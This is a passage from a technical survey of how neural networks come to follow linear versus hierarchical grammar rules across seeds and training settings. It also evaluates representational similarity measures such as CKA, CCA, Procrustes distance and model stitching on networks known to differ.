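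Most seeds reached 80% on the diagnostic set at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely did. Slow learning alone doesn't seem to explain the shallow networks' low scores. Zhao and colleagues trained three-layer networks for 600,000 steps on a related data mix, and most stayed around 70%.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that every run on the original data fell to 0% on the diagnostic set after its training loss had converged, so all of them followed the linear rule at that point. Their scores rose only later, and many swung up and down on the way.

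Two checkpoints from one such run can therefore have equal in-distribution accuracy and almost equal loss, yet give opposite answers on the diagnostic set. Checkpoints from two different runs could differ in the same way just because one run is further along. A researcher who matched them by loss could easily conclude instead that one training recipe leads to the linear rule and the other to the hierarchical rule.

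Loss matching can't correct this, because it turns small errors in the loss into large errors in the matched accuracy. Suppose the baseline's loss falls by only 0.0005 while its diagnostic accuracy rises from 0% to 90%. An error of 0.0002 in the loss then shifts the matched accuracy by 36 points.

### How the copied statements affect the rule

Qin and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied only the copied statements. They trained six-layer networks on each dataset, using 50 seeds per dataset. A statement is center-embedded if a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". It is right-branching if the extra clause comes at the end, as in "the dogs that do wait".

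With only center-embedded statements to copy, the networks strongly favored the hierarchical rule. With only right-branching statements, or none at all, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the demands of predicting the next word. The last few words are enough in a right-branching sentence, because each verb closely follows its subject, but a center-embedded sentence requires the network to keep track of the subject across a whole clause.

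Small changes to the mix of training statements had large effects. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on 99% right-branching and 1% center-embedded statements reliably learned the linear rule. With only right-branching statements, accuracy was about 25%, the chance level for four auxiliaries, so these networks had learned neither rule.

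To measure how much a run's accuracy swings, they saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation:

TV = average over checkpoints of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|

Over 150 checkpoints, a run that climbs once from 0% to 100% has a TV of about 0.7 points, while one that jumps by 20 points between every two checkpoints has a TV of 20. In all five mixes, the runs with stable scores ended near 0% or 100%, and the unstable ones often ended in between. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, some stable seeds ended with the linear rule and others with the hierarchical one. Comparing one run per dataset could therefore give almost any result, so a fair comparison would use the share of seeds that end with each rule.

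A network's score can be stable even if the network hasn't learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among the center-embedded statements. With fewer than 5, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule.

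The effect is weaker in natural text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia in two stages and tested whether verbs agreed with their subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun. The second stage contained only English sentences that fit both rules. When the first stage was also in English, adding sentences to it that fit only the hierarchical rule raised final accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% (chance is 50%). The gain was 1.7 points when the first stage was in German and 0.5 when it was in Japanese. The benefit disappeared when the same English words had different token numbers in the two stages, so the models had probably not learned a general preference for hierarchical rules.

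### The training objective

The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives with five seeds each. Language modeling, which trains the network to predict every word of the statement and the question, gave an average diagnostic accuracy of about 75%, and some seeds reached 100%. With the same settings, no seed reached 100% under the other four objectives, such as predicting only the question.

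They suggest that predicting whole sentences favors the hierarchical rule because a hierarchical grammar can be the simplest description of all the words together. They tested this on a subject-verb agreement task by scoring grammars on simplicity and fit to the data. With more varied data, the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and the networks tended to follow the hierarchical rule. With less varied data, a linear grammar scored higher, and the networks didn't tend toward either rule.

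The other objectives may only delay the hierarchical rule or make it less likely to appear. One of them is the same as language modeling except that it ignores errors on the statement. With 12 layers instead of 6, three of the five seeds trained on it scored 100%. All the runs lasted 300,000 steps, so we can't tell whether the remaining seeds would have switched later.

### Both rules in one network

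Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside their network, a six-layer transformer with 48 attention heads. They searched for sets of heads to switch off, without changing any weights, so that the remaining subnetwork followed one of the rules.

At step 15,000, the full network scored 30% on the diagnostic set. One search found a hierarchical subnetwork that scored 100%, and another found a linear subnetwork that scored 0% but still got the in-distribution questions right. The linear subnetwork first appeared around step 6,000. The hierarchical one appeared around step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Both could still be found at the end of training.

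Two checks suggest that the search didn't create these rules itself, even though it had 48 heads to choose from. It failed on networks with random weights. In a more demanding check, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, and the search found no linear subnetwork in 128 attempts with different settings. It also found no hierarchical subnetwork when they added examples that fit only the linear rule.

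The late switch therefore looks like a change in the balance between two mechanisms that are both present early in training. The full network follows different rules at an early and a late checkpoint, but it contains the same two kinds of subnetwork at both. Two networks that both follow the hierarchical rule can also differ inside, because one trained on ambiguous data may still contain a linear subnetwork and one trained with the extra examples doesn't.

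The search found neither subnetwork in networks with one head per layer, even though these networks averaged about 70% on the diagnostic set. They may use a mechanism that switching off whole heads can't isolate.

### Training until the diagnostic score settles

The simplest remedy is to keep training both runs until their diagnostic scores stop changing. This would have prevented the early conclusion that transformers only learn the linear rule. It also gives some evidence that differences between seeds can last. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting for 600,000 steps, twice the usual length. With six layers and 90% center-embedded statements, most seeds reached 100%, but some were still at 0%. Similarly, BERT models near the centres of their clusters moved even closer to them with more training.

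A flat score can still be misleading, because learning-rate decay may have stopped the network from changing. Continuing training at a constant learning rate would test this. However, in some of Qin and colleagues' runs, the score kept swinging even as the learning rate fell.

A score that stays at 0% is the hardest to interpret, because every run on the original data passed through 0% too. If none of 50 seeds has switched by step 300,000, the true share of seeds that switch by then is probably below 6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). But we can't infer from this how many would switch by step 600,000.

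Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a similar ambiguity in networks that check whether brackets are balanced. On unfamiliar strings, some one-layer networks ended up judging by the first bracket alone, while others ended up comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Many of the networks that compared numbers had earlier gone through stages with the same diagnostic accuracy as the first-bracket networks and in-distribution accuracy of at least 99%. The first-bracket networks might therefore be stuck at a stage that the others left, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that both used the same shortcut.

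Searching for subnetworks could help interpret runs that stay at 0%. If such a run already contains a hierarchical subnetwork, a late switch to the hierarchical rule is plausible. If repeated searches find none in that run but succeed in baseline runs that also score 0%, the run has probably learned a different solution.

### Aligning runs on a diagnostic loss

A second remedy is to align the runs by their loss on the diagnostic questions, which can keep changing after the training loss has flattened. This loss can also change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the probability of the correct first word, "does", rises from 1% to 45%, while that of "doesn't" falls from 99% to 55%. The network still answers "doesn't", so its accuracy stays at 0%, but its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8.

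A statistical test on this loss confirmed that the networks Zhao and colleagues trained from different seeds fall into separate groups, so counting only the most likely answer can't explain the split between 0% and 100%.

This alignment is also ambiguous. On the original data, diagnostic accuracy falls to 0% before it rises, so the same diagnostic loss can occur before and after the linear stage. In a run that swings, it can occur many times. As with any alignment, checking the match also requires another measurement.

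Which rule a network appears to favor can also depend on how much of its output is measured. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, measured the probability that a network would produce each rule's output. An ordinary transformer favored the hierarchical rule on the first word but the linear rule on the full question. For example, a network might start with the correct auxiliary 60% of the time but never finish that question correctly. If it starts with the wrong auxiliary the other 40% of the time and completes the linear rule's question in 30% of those cases, it produces the full linear question 12% of the time and never produces the full hierarchical one. Two runs that match on the first word could therefore differ on the rest of the question.

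A high diagnostic score can also come from a third rule. In a task that changes verbs from past to present tense, Ahuja and colleagues found that a network trained to predict only the output scored nearly as well as a language model. But in that diagnostic set, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so the rule "agree with the first noun" also gives the right answers. A linear classifier recovered the words' grammatical categories with 99% accuracy from the language model's final layer but only 50% from the other network's, so the two probably used different rules.

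Attention patterns could serve as the further measurement. Li and colleagues trained 79 transformers on question formation, and all of them had perfect in-distribution accuracy. A pattern of attention on ordinary sentences predicted which rule each network would follow on the diagnostic set. But disabling the pattern didn't change the networks' answers, so the pattern can help tell the networks apart but doesn't show how they apply the rule.

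### Comparing whole trajectories

The third remedy is to compare the order of the stages each run goes through. A faster version of the original run would still pass through the linear rule, however briefly. Qin and colleagues report that when the copied statements all favor one rule, networks learn it directly, without a gradual transition. If a run on center-embedded statements never follows the linear rule, speed alone can't explain the difference, even if the run ends at 100% like the baseline. Checkpoints must be frequent enough to catch a short linear stage. Even then, a different path doesn't prove that the final mechanisms differ.

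Mao and colleagues compared paths through the space of predictions. Such a path would show the switch between rules only if it included predictions on the diagnostic questions, because the linear and hierarchical rules make the same predictions on ordinary questions. Progress towards the correct in-distribution answers also can't be used to align the runs at this stage, because it has stopped.

Another method fits a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) uses this method and links "detour states" to how quickly runs converge and how much they depend on the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) applies it to fifty pre-training runs of Pythia language models. Nearly all the runs went through their states in a linear sequence, and runs of the same size changed state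 at about the same steps. Two seeds at 410 million parameters were exceptions.

*PolyPythias* summarises each run by counting its checkpoints in each state. These counts change if a run passes through the same states at a different speed, so a test for speed effects should compare the order of the states instead. Even the order could miss a change of grammar rule, since Murty and colleagues found that weight norms grew in all their networks, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. A better indicator was how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate the network's own. The approximation was closest at the network depth where most seeds learned the rule.

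## Centered kernel alignment tested on models known to differ

Measures of representational similarity compare two networks on ordinary inputs. Unlike a diagnostic set, they don't require anyone to guess the candidate rules beforehand. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most popular of these measures, and several teams have tested it on networks they already knew were different. It detects some differences but misses others that strongly affect behaviour.

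### Four ways to compare two layers

Suppose two networks process the same N inputs. Let X be the table of activations for a layer of the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y be the corresponding table for a layer of the second. Researchers first subtract each column's average from its entries, so that every neuron has a mean activation of zero.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Its usual, linear form is

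CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. To get the numerator another way, take the dot product of two inputs' rows in X, multiply it by the dot product of the same two inputs' rows in Y, and add this up over all pairs of inputs. CKA is therefore high when inputs that are similar to each other in one network are also similar to each other in the other.

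Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. This correlation is ρ₁. A second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, gives ρ₂, and so on up to the number of neurons D. The simplest summary is the average:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_D) / D

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces this with a weighted average, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the dot products between the i-th weighted sum of X, scaled to length 1, and each column of X. Correlations that involve more of the activity in X therefore count for more.

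The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation of one representation onto the other. If X and Y have the same width and are both scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, its square is

d² = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖² over all rotations and reflections Q = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The squared distance is 0 for representations that match perfectly after rotation and at most 2.

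Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, apply it to language models. They run an input x through the early layers of network f, pass the activations through a connecting function φ, and feed the result to the later layers of network g:

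stitched output = g_late(φ(f_early(x)))

They then measure how well the stitched network does the task. The function φ can be the identity, which passes the activations on unchanged, or a small linear layer that they train while both networks stay frozen.

These measures ignore different transformations of a representation:

| Measure | Reordered neurons | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear transformation |
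|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| Mean CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| PWCCA | Ignores | Responds | Ignores | Responds |
| Procrustes, after scaling | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| Stitching, identity | Responds | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| Stitching, trained linear layer | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore every invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations, because such transformations affect training. There is a good argument on the other side, since the network's output stays the same if the next layer's weights are multiplied by the inverse. But in linear networks, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different initial weights also tend to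 share their directions of largest variance, and a measure that ignores how much activations vary in each direction can't use this. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks that differed in initial weights or in width, and the earlier measures did not.

### A large shared feature can hide a small difference

The weight that CKA gives to large variances can also hide differences. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron carries the same feature in both networks, with a variance of 100. The second has a variance of 1 and carries unrelated features in the two networks. If all three features are uncorrelated, then after division by N

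XᵀX = YᵀY = diag(100, 1) and YᵀX = diag(100, 0)

so CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999. If the shared feature has a variance of 1 as well, CKA is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

The shared feature makes up 100/101 of the total variance in the first case and half of it in the second, so the squared Procrustes distances are 2 − 2 × 100/101 ≈ 0.02 and 2 − 2 × 1/2 = 1.

| Measure | Shared feature has variance 100 | Shared feature has variance 1 |
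|---|---|---|
| CKA (1 = same) | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA (1 = same) | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Mean CCA (1 = same) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = same) | 0.02 | 1 |

The small feature may matter more than the shared one. Suppose the shared feature is the length of a sentence, while the second neuron encodes who did what to whom in one network and the number of overlapping words in the other. Later layers can amplify a small feature with large weights, so these two networks could follow different rules even with a CKA of 0.9999. The Procrustes distance is also small, but about 200 times the CKA distance (1 − CKA) of 0.0001. Whether either distance is large enough to count as a difference depends on how much it varies across seeds.

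Mean CCA is 0.5 in both cases because it ignores variance. It would also be 0.5 if the second neurons carried only noise that no later layer used. By contrast, a network stitched with a trained linear layer φ works if the later layers of g use only the shared feature, but fails if they depend on g's own second feature, because φ can't reconstruct that feature from unrelated ones.

Ding and colleagues derive a more general version of this contrast for two representations that vary along the same directions but by different amounts. The squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CKA depends on the products of their squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate. CCA gives a distance of zero, however much the non-zero singular values differ.

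### Deleting most of a layer

To see how much this matters in real networks, Ding and colleagues took BERT-base models pre-trained with different seeds and split a layer's activations into principal components. They then deleted components, starting with those with the least variance, and compared the altered layer with the original.

They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the layer's activations. On the intact last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the time this accuracy has dropped a lot, a good measure should give a distance larger than the one between networks that differ only in their random seed.

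| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds that between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When the CKA distance crossed the threshold, only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. A CKA score within the spread between seeds is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

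PWCCA does best here, but in the test comparing the effects of seed and depth, changing the seed affected it more than large changes in depth did. CKA did better on that test. Under CKA, layer 7 of one network was closer to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. The Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five layers apart. No measure did best on both tests, and the Procrustes distance ranked in the middle each time.

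### Predicting behaviour from ordinary inputs

Both tests assume that we know which differences matter. Models trained from different seeds can behave very differently outside the training distribution, as the 100 BERT models do on HANS, and then a measure should respond to the seed. So Ding and colleagues built a benchmark that compares distances between representations with differences in behaviour. In each set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some test as a reference. They then computed how far every other representation was from the reference and how much lower its accuracy was. The measure's score is the rank correlation between these distances and accuracy gaps, which is 1 if they rank the representations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

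| What differs between the representations | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for matching questions with answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Probe for film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, non-entailed word-overlap pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
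| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Training seed | CIFAR-10C (photographs with noise, blur and other damage) | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no score for the photographs because the layers have more neurons than there are images.

The HANS result is encouraging because the measures picked up some of the difference in out-of-distribution accuracy using only activations from ordinary MNLI sentences. But a correlation of 0.57 across 100 networks leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the distance between one pair of networks is a poor guide to whether they will differ on HANS.

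In the last three rows, the measures are close to useless. On the number pairs, the correlation was not statistically significant at most layers. The average for the photographs combines 19 types of damage, and the Procrustes correlation ranged from −0.23 for changed contrast to 0.17 for a type of noise.

The benchmark is also less useful for finding different mechanisms because it treats two networks with equal accuracy as equal, even if they get different examples wrong. Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate network as the reference partly because two poor networks may fail in different ways and be further from each other than from a good one. Results can depend on which difference in behaviour CKA is tested against. For BERT models trained on film reviews, *ReSi*, the benchmark of similarity measures, found that CKA distances had a correlation of −0.06 with gaps in accuracy but 0.48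 with differences in the probabilities that the models gave to each answer.

### The BERT models layer by layer

Brown and colleagues used stitching and CKA to find where in the network the BERT models differ. They took the ten networks with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS and the ten with the lowest, and compared all 190 pairs on MNLI. For stitching, they used the identity as the connecting function, which is reasonable because all of these networks were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy, and such networks don't seem to differ by a reordering of their neurons.

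When the first network supplied up to about three quarters of the layers, stitching barely lowered accuracy, whichever groups the two networks came from. Beyond that point, stitching a high-scoring network to a low-scoring one lowered MNLI accuracy considerably, but stitching two networks from the same group still barely lowered it. CKA also distinguished the groups only in the late layers.

One sentence in the paper reverses the CKA result, describing late-layer scores as higher between the groups than within them, which would make each network more similar to the other group than to its own. This is probably a mistake, since the appendix describes the two groups as diverging in the late layers and forming separate clusters when distances are computed from CKA.

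They conclude that all the networks compute generally useful features in their early layers, and differ only near the end of the network in whether they rely on word overlap or use syntax. This fits the stitching results, but all 20 networks had the same starting point and only three epochs of fine-tuning, so their early layers may not have changed much.

At first sight, the contrast with the modest correlations that Ding and colleagues report has an easy explanation. Their score of 0.46 for CKA is an average over all 12 layers, and an average could hide a strong signal in the late ones. But their results for single layers show the reverse:

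| Layer | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

CKA tracks HANS accuracy best in the middle layers and worst in the last layer, where Brown and colleagues found a clear separation.

The choice of networks can explain part of this. One study ranked all 100 networks, while the other compared only the 20 extreme ones. A measure could place the 12 lowest-scoring networks furthest from the reference but order the networks at random within that group and within the other 88. It would separate the two groups perfectly, yet its rank correlation over all 100 networks would be only about 0.32. A correlation of 0.19 in layer 12 is therefore compatible with a visible gap between the extremes.

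Very small differences in the middle layers can produce the high correlation there, because they are enough to put 100 networks in roughly the right order. In stitching tests, a network's later layers can still solve MNLI with middle-layer activations from the other group. So the two groups may already differ slightly by layer 7 and more strongly from layer 10 onwards. The teams may also have measured different activations. Brown and colleagues used every token position, including the padding after short sentences, and recorded each block's output before the network adds it to the block's input.

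The study has two limits as a test for different solutions. Brown and colleagues sorted the networks by HANS accuracy first and did not try to recover the groups from CKA or stitching alone, as a researcher without a diagnostic set would have to do. They also had no pair of networks that differed only in training time, and early and late checkpoints from one run might also stitch badly in the last layers.

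### Shared and separate pre-training

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low correlations on the antonym and number tests. First, the networks in these tests come from ten different pre-training seeds, while those in the HANS comparison share their pre-training. Separate pre-training could produce many differences in the activations that are unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Second, accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, so there was less to predict.

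If we compare curricula by training one language model from scratch on shuffled texts and another on sorted texts, the two share no pre-training, so they are more like the networks on which every measure did badly.

*ReSi* offers more evidence because it compares networks that were deliberately trained to differ. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures in six tests, one of which adds a shortcut to the training data. In images, the shortcut is a small dot whose colour indicates the category, and in text it is an extra token that indicates the label. The shortcut is always correct for one group of networks, correct most of the time for another, and uninformative for a third. Each group has five networks trained with different seeds.

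All the networks then process the same test inputs with random shortcuts. A network that relies on the dot will do badly on these, so the designers could check that the groups behaved differently. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs are from the same group, so a random ranking scores about 0.29.

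| Networks | Starting point | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Different pre-trained copies | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| BERT, film reviews | Different pre-trained copies | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | One pre-trained copy | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ALBERT, film reviews | One pre-trained copy | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | One pre-trained copy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
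| SmolLM2, film reviews | One pre-trained copy | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, and SmolLM2 is a newer language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The Jaccard measure is computed from each input's ten nearest neighbours in each of the two representations. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists.

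CKA scores higher for the language models that share a pre-trained copy, as the explanation predicts. However, these models also differ in size and design, and the Procrustes distance does worse on ALBERT than on BERT for MNLI. The ResNet-18 networks share no pre-trained copy, yet every measure in the table separates them perfectly, so separate training doesn't always hide a difference in mechanism. Learning to classify by a coloured dot may change the last layer far more than whatever makes seeds differ on CIFAR-10C.

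No measure did best everywhere. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graph data such as citation networks. Small choices in how a measure is applied also affect its score. In a test that compared BERT models trained on true and random labels for film reviews, the Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the representations were scaled to the same overall size and 0.86 when they were not. Someone who tries several measures and reports only one could therefore argue either that two networks learned the same solution or that they learned different ones.

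Except in a test of depth, *ReSi* uses only the last layer before the output, because it could check at that layer whether a network had learned the shortcut. It also notes that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently inside, so a measure could lose points for correctly separating them.

### Too few inputs or too few neurons

CKA as defined above is greater than zero even for unrelated representations. Each input has a positive dot product with itself in both networks, whatever they have learned, and these terms add to the numerator. This upward bias grows as the number of neurons increases relative to the number of inputs.

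Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with tables of random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, although the tables had nothing in common. They also cite an approximation for random data, which for two layers of the same width D simplifies to

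expected CKA ≈ D / (D + N + 1)

For layers as wide as BERT-base's (D = 768), this gives 0.88 with 100 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a CKA of 0.9 on a few hundred sentences may still greatly overstate how similar the layers are.

The standard correction leaves out each input's dot product with itself. The corrected score can range from −1 to 1, and it stayed near zero for the random tables. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one table, so that each row of X is compared with the activations for a different input. When they did this with image classifiers and brain recordings, the corrected score fell to zero, but the uncorrected score barely changed, which means it mostly didn't depend on what the image showed. The same check takes little compute for two networks.

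If all the networks have the same width and are compared on the same inputs, the bias affects every pair similarly and changes their ranking less than their scores. The bias is a bigger problem when the networks or layers differ in width, because it can then create a false trend.

The corrected version has a bias of its own when researchers record only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates the similarity. If both representations have effective dimension γ and the researcher samples Q neurons from each, the expected score is roughly

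true CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

The effective dimension is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It is 1.02 in the example with variances of 100 and 1, and 2 when the variances are equal. With 200 neurons from a representation of effective dimension 300, two perfectly aligned networks would score about 0.40.

Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling, and it recovered scores near 1 in a simulation of this kind. They developed it for brain recordings, which always miss most of the neurons. Researchers can usually record a whole layer of an artificial network, so the correction matters mainly when they save a random subset of neurons to reduce storage.

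### Matching activations across training

None of these tests includes two checkpoints from the same run, so they can't show whether a measure distinguishes different solutions from different stages of progress toward the same one. Sharon and Dar (2024) partly fill this gap in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* They trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs at a small constant learning rate and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs.

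The resulting maps often contain blocks of epochs with similar representations, separated by faster changes. In some layers the blocks match three phases: learning general patterns, memorising unusual or mislabelled examples, and changing further after the network fits nearly all of its training data. In one case, after a convolutional network trained with the Adam optimiser had fitted its data, its first layer had moved back towards its random initial state and was more similar to it than to the checkpoints with the best test results. A low CKA between two networks can therefore come from comparing them at different points on the same training path.

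The same kind of map can compare two runs. Suppose two baseline seeds have a CKA of 0.92 in layer 10 at their best-matching checkpoints. A researcher then compares the last checkpoint of a curriculum run with every saved checkpoint of a baseline run. If the best score is 0.91, at step 12,000, the curriculum run looks like the baseline at that step. If the score never exceeds 0.70, no saved baseline checkpoint has a similar representation.

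The best match should also fall at the same step for every layer. If layer 3 fits the baseline best at step 12,000 and layer 10 at step 6,000, no single time-alignment function works for both. However, Sharon and Dar found that layers changed together in a vision transformer but not in a residual network, so two baseline seeds might also match at different steps in different layers. The researcher should check how often this happens before attributing such a mismatch to the curriculum.

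A low CKA score at every checkpoint doesn't prove that two models learned different solutions. Brown and colleagues compared the middle layers of Pythia language models of different sizes. The models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters were similar to one another, but the one with 2.8 billion was unlike all of them. Benchmark results didn't show this difference, since performance in the family improves steadily with size. They point out that the 2.8 billion model's attention heads are unusually narrow, with 80 dimensions compared with 128 or 256 in the other three. The model may process text differently, or it may store the same information in another format, and CKA can't distinguish between these possibilities.

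Stitching, which feeds one model's activations into another through a trained linear layer, can help with this question, especially when done in both directions. Brown and colleagues tried it on small language models that differed in their activation function (GeLU or SoLU), which determines how strongly a neuron responds to its input. They found that feeding GeLU activations into a SoLU model raised the loss less than the reverse. They suggest that the GeLU models' representations may contain everything useful in the SoLU models' representations and more. CKA would not show this difference because it gives the same score in both directions.

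For two training runs, a one-way failure of this kind could mean that one run is further along and has learned more features. If stitching fails in both directions, each network has something the other lacks, which is harder to explain by a difference in speed. Speed could still be the cause if training discards early features as it adds new ones, so the researcher would also have to stitch the changed run to earlier checkpoints of the baseline.

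## Networks whose representations and behaviour come apart

A similarity score can be low when two networks compute the same thing and high when they don't. Both errors occur even in networks small enough to work through by hand.

### One function, many hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The input weights W₁ turn an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the output weights W₂ turn those into the output W₂W₁x. Inserting an invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged:

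(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations become Qh, so Q can rotate or stretch them as long as the output weights undo the change. The hidden layer can also carry information that doesn't affect the output. In the example below, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

| Network | W₁, row by row | Hidden activations | W₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 0) | x₁ and 0 | (1, 0) | x₁ |
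| B | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0 and x₁ | (0, 1) | x₁ |
| C | (1, 0), (0, 10) | x₁ and 10x₂ | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| D | (1, 0), (0, 10) | x₁ and 10x₂ | (0, 0.1) | x₂ |

A and B differ only in the order of their neurons, so their CKA is 1. A and C give the same output for every possible input, but their CKA is

1² / (1 × √(1² + 100²)) ≈ 0.01

because C's second neuron, which its output weights ignore, has a variance of 100. C and D have identical hidden layers and a CKA of 1, yet their outputs are unrelated.

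Noise can have the same effect as C's unused neuron. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows analytically that if two representations are identical except that one also contains strong irrelevant noise, their CKA falls to about √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions the shared part occupies and P is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/P) is 0.1.

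### Constraints that restore the link

Braun and colleagues sort the solutions with the lowest possible loss by what else they minimise.

| Quantity the solution minimises | Does the task fix how similar inputs are in the hidden layer? |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | No |
| Size of the product W₂W₁ | No |
| Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

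"Size" means the sum of squared entries. Under either of the last two constraints, all solutions to a task are rotations or reflections of one another, so CKA between them is 1. In the example, the squared weights of A and B add up to 2, the minimum for this output, while C's add up to 102. But a network that satisfies one constraint generally has different representations from a network that satisfies the other.

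Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs imposes either constraint, since both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does restore the link between representation and behaviour. For example, adding 0.1 to C's second output weight adds x₂ to the output, but the same change in A has no effect because A's second neuron outputs zero.

Ordinary training may remove some of this freedom. Liu and colleagues showed that it can drift towards flatter minima, where small changes to the weights matter less. The analysis covers every solution, including ones that training would rarely reach.

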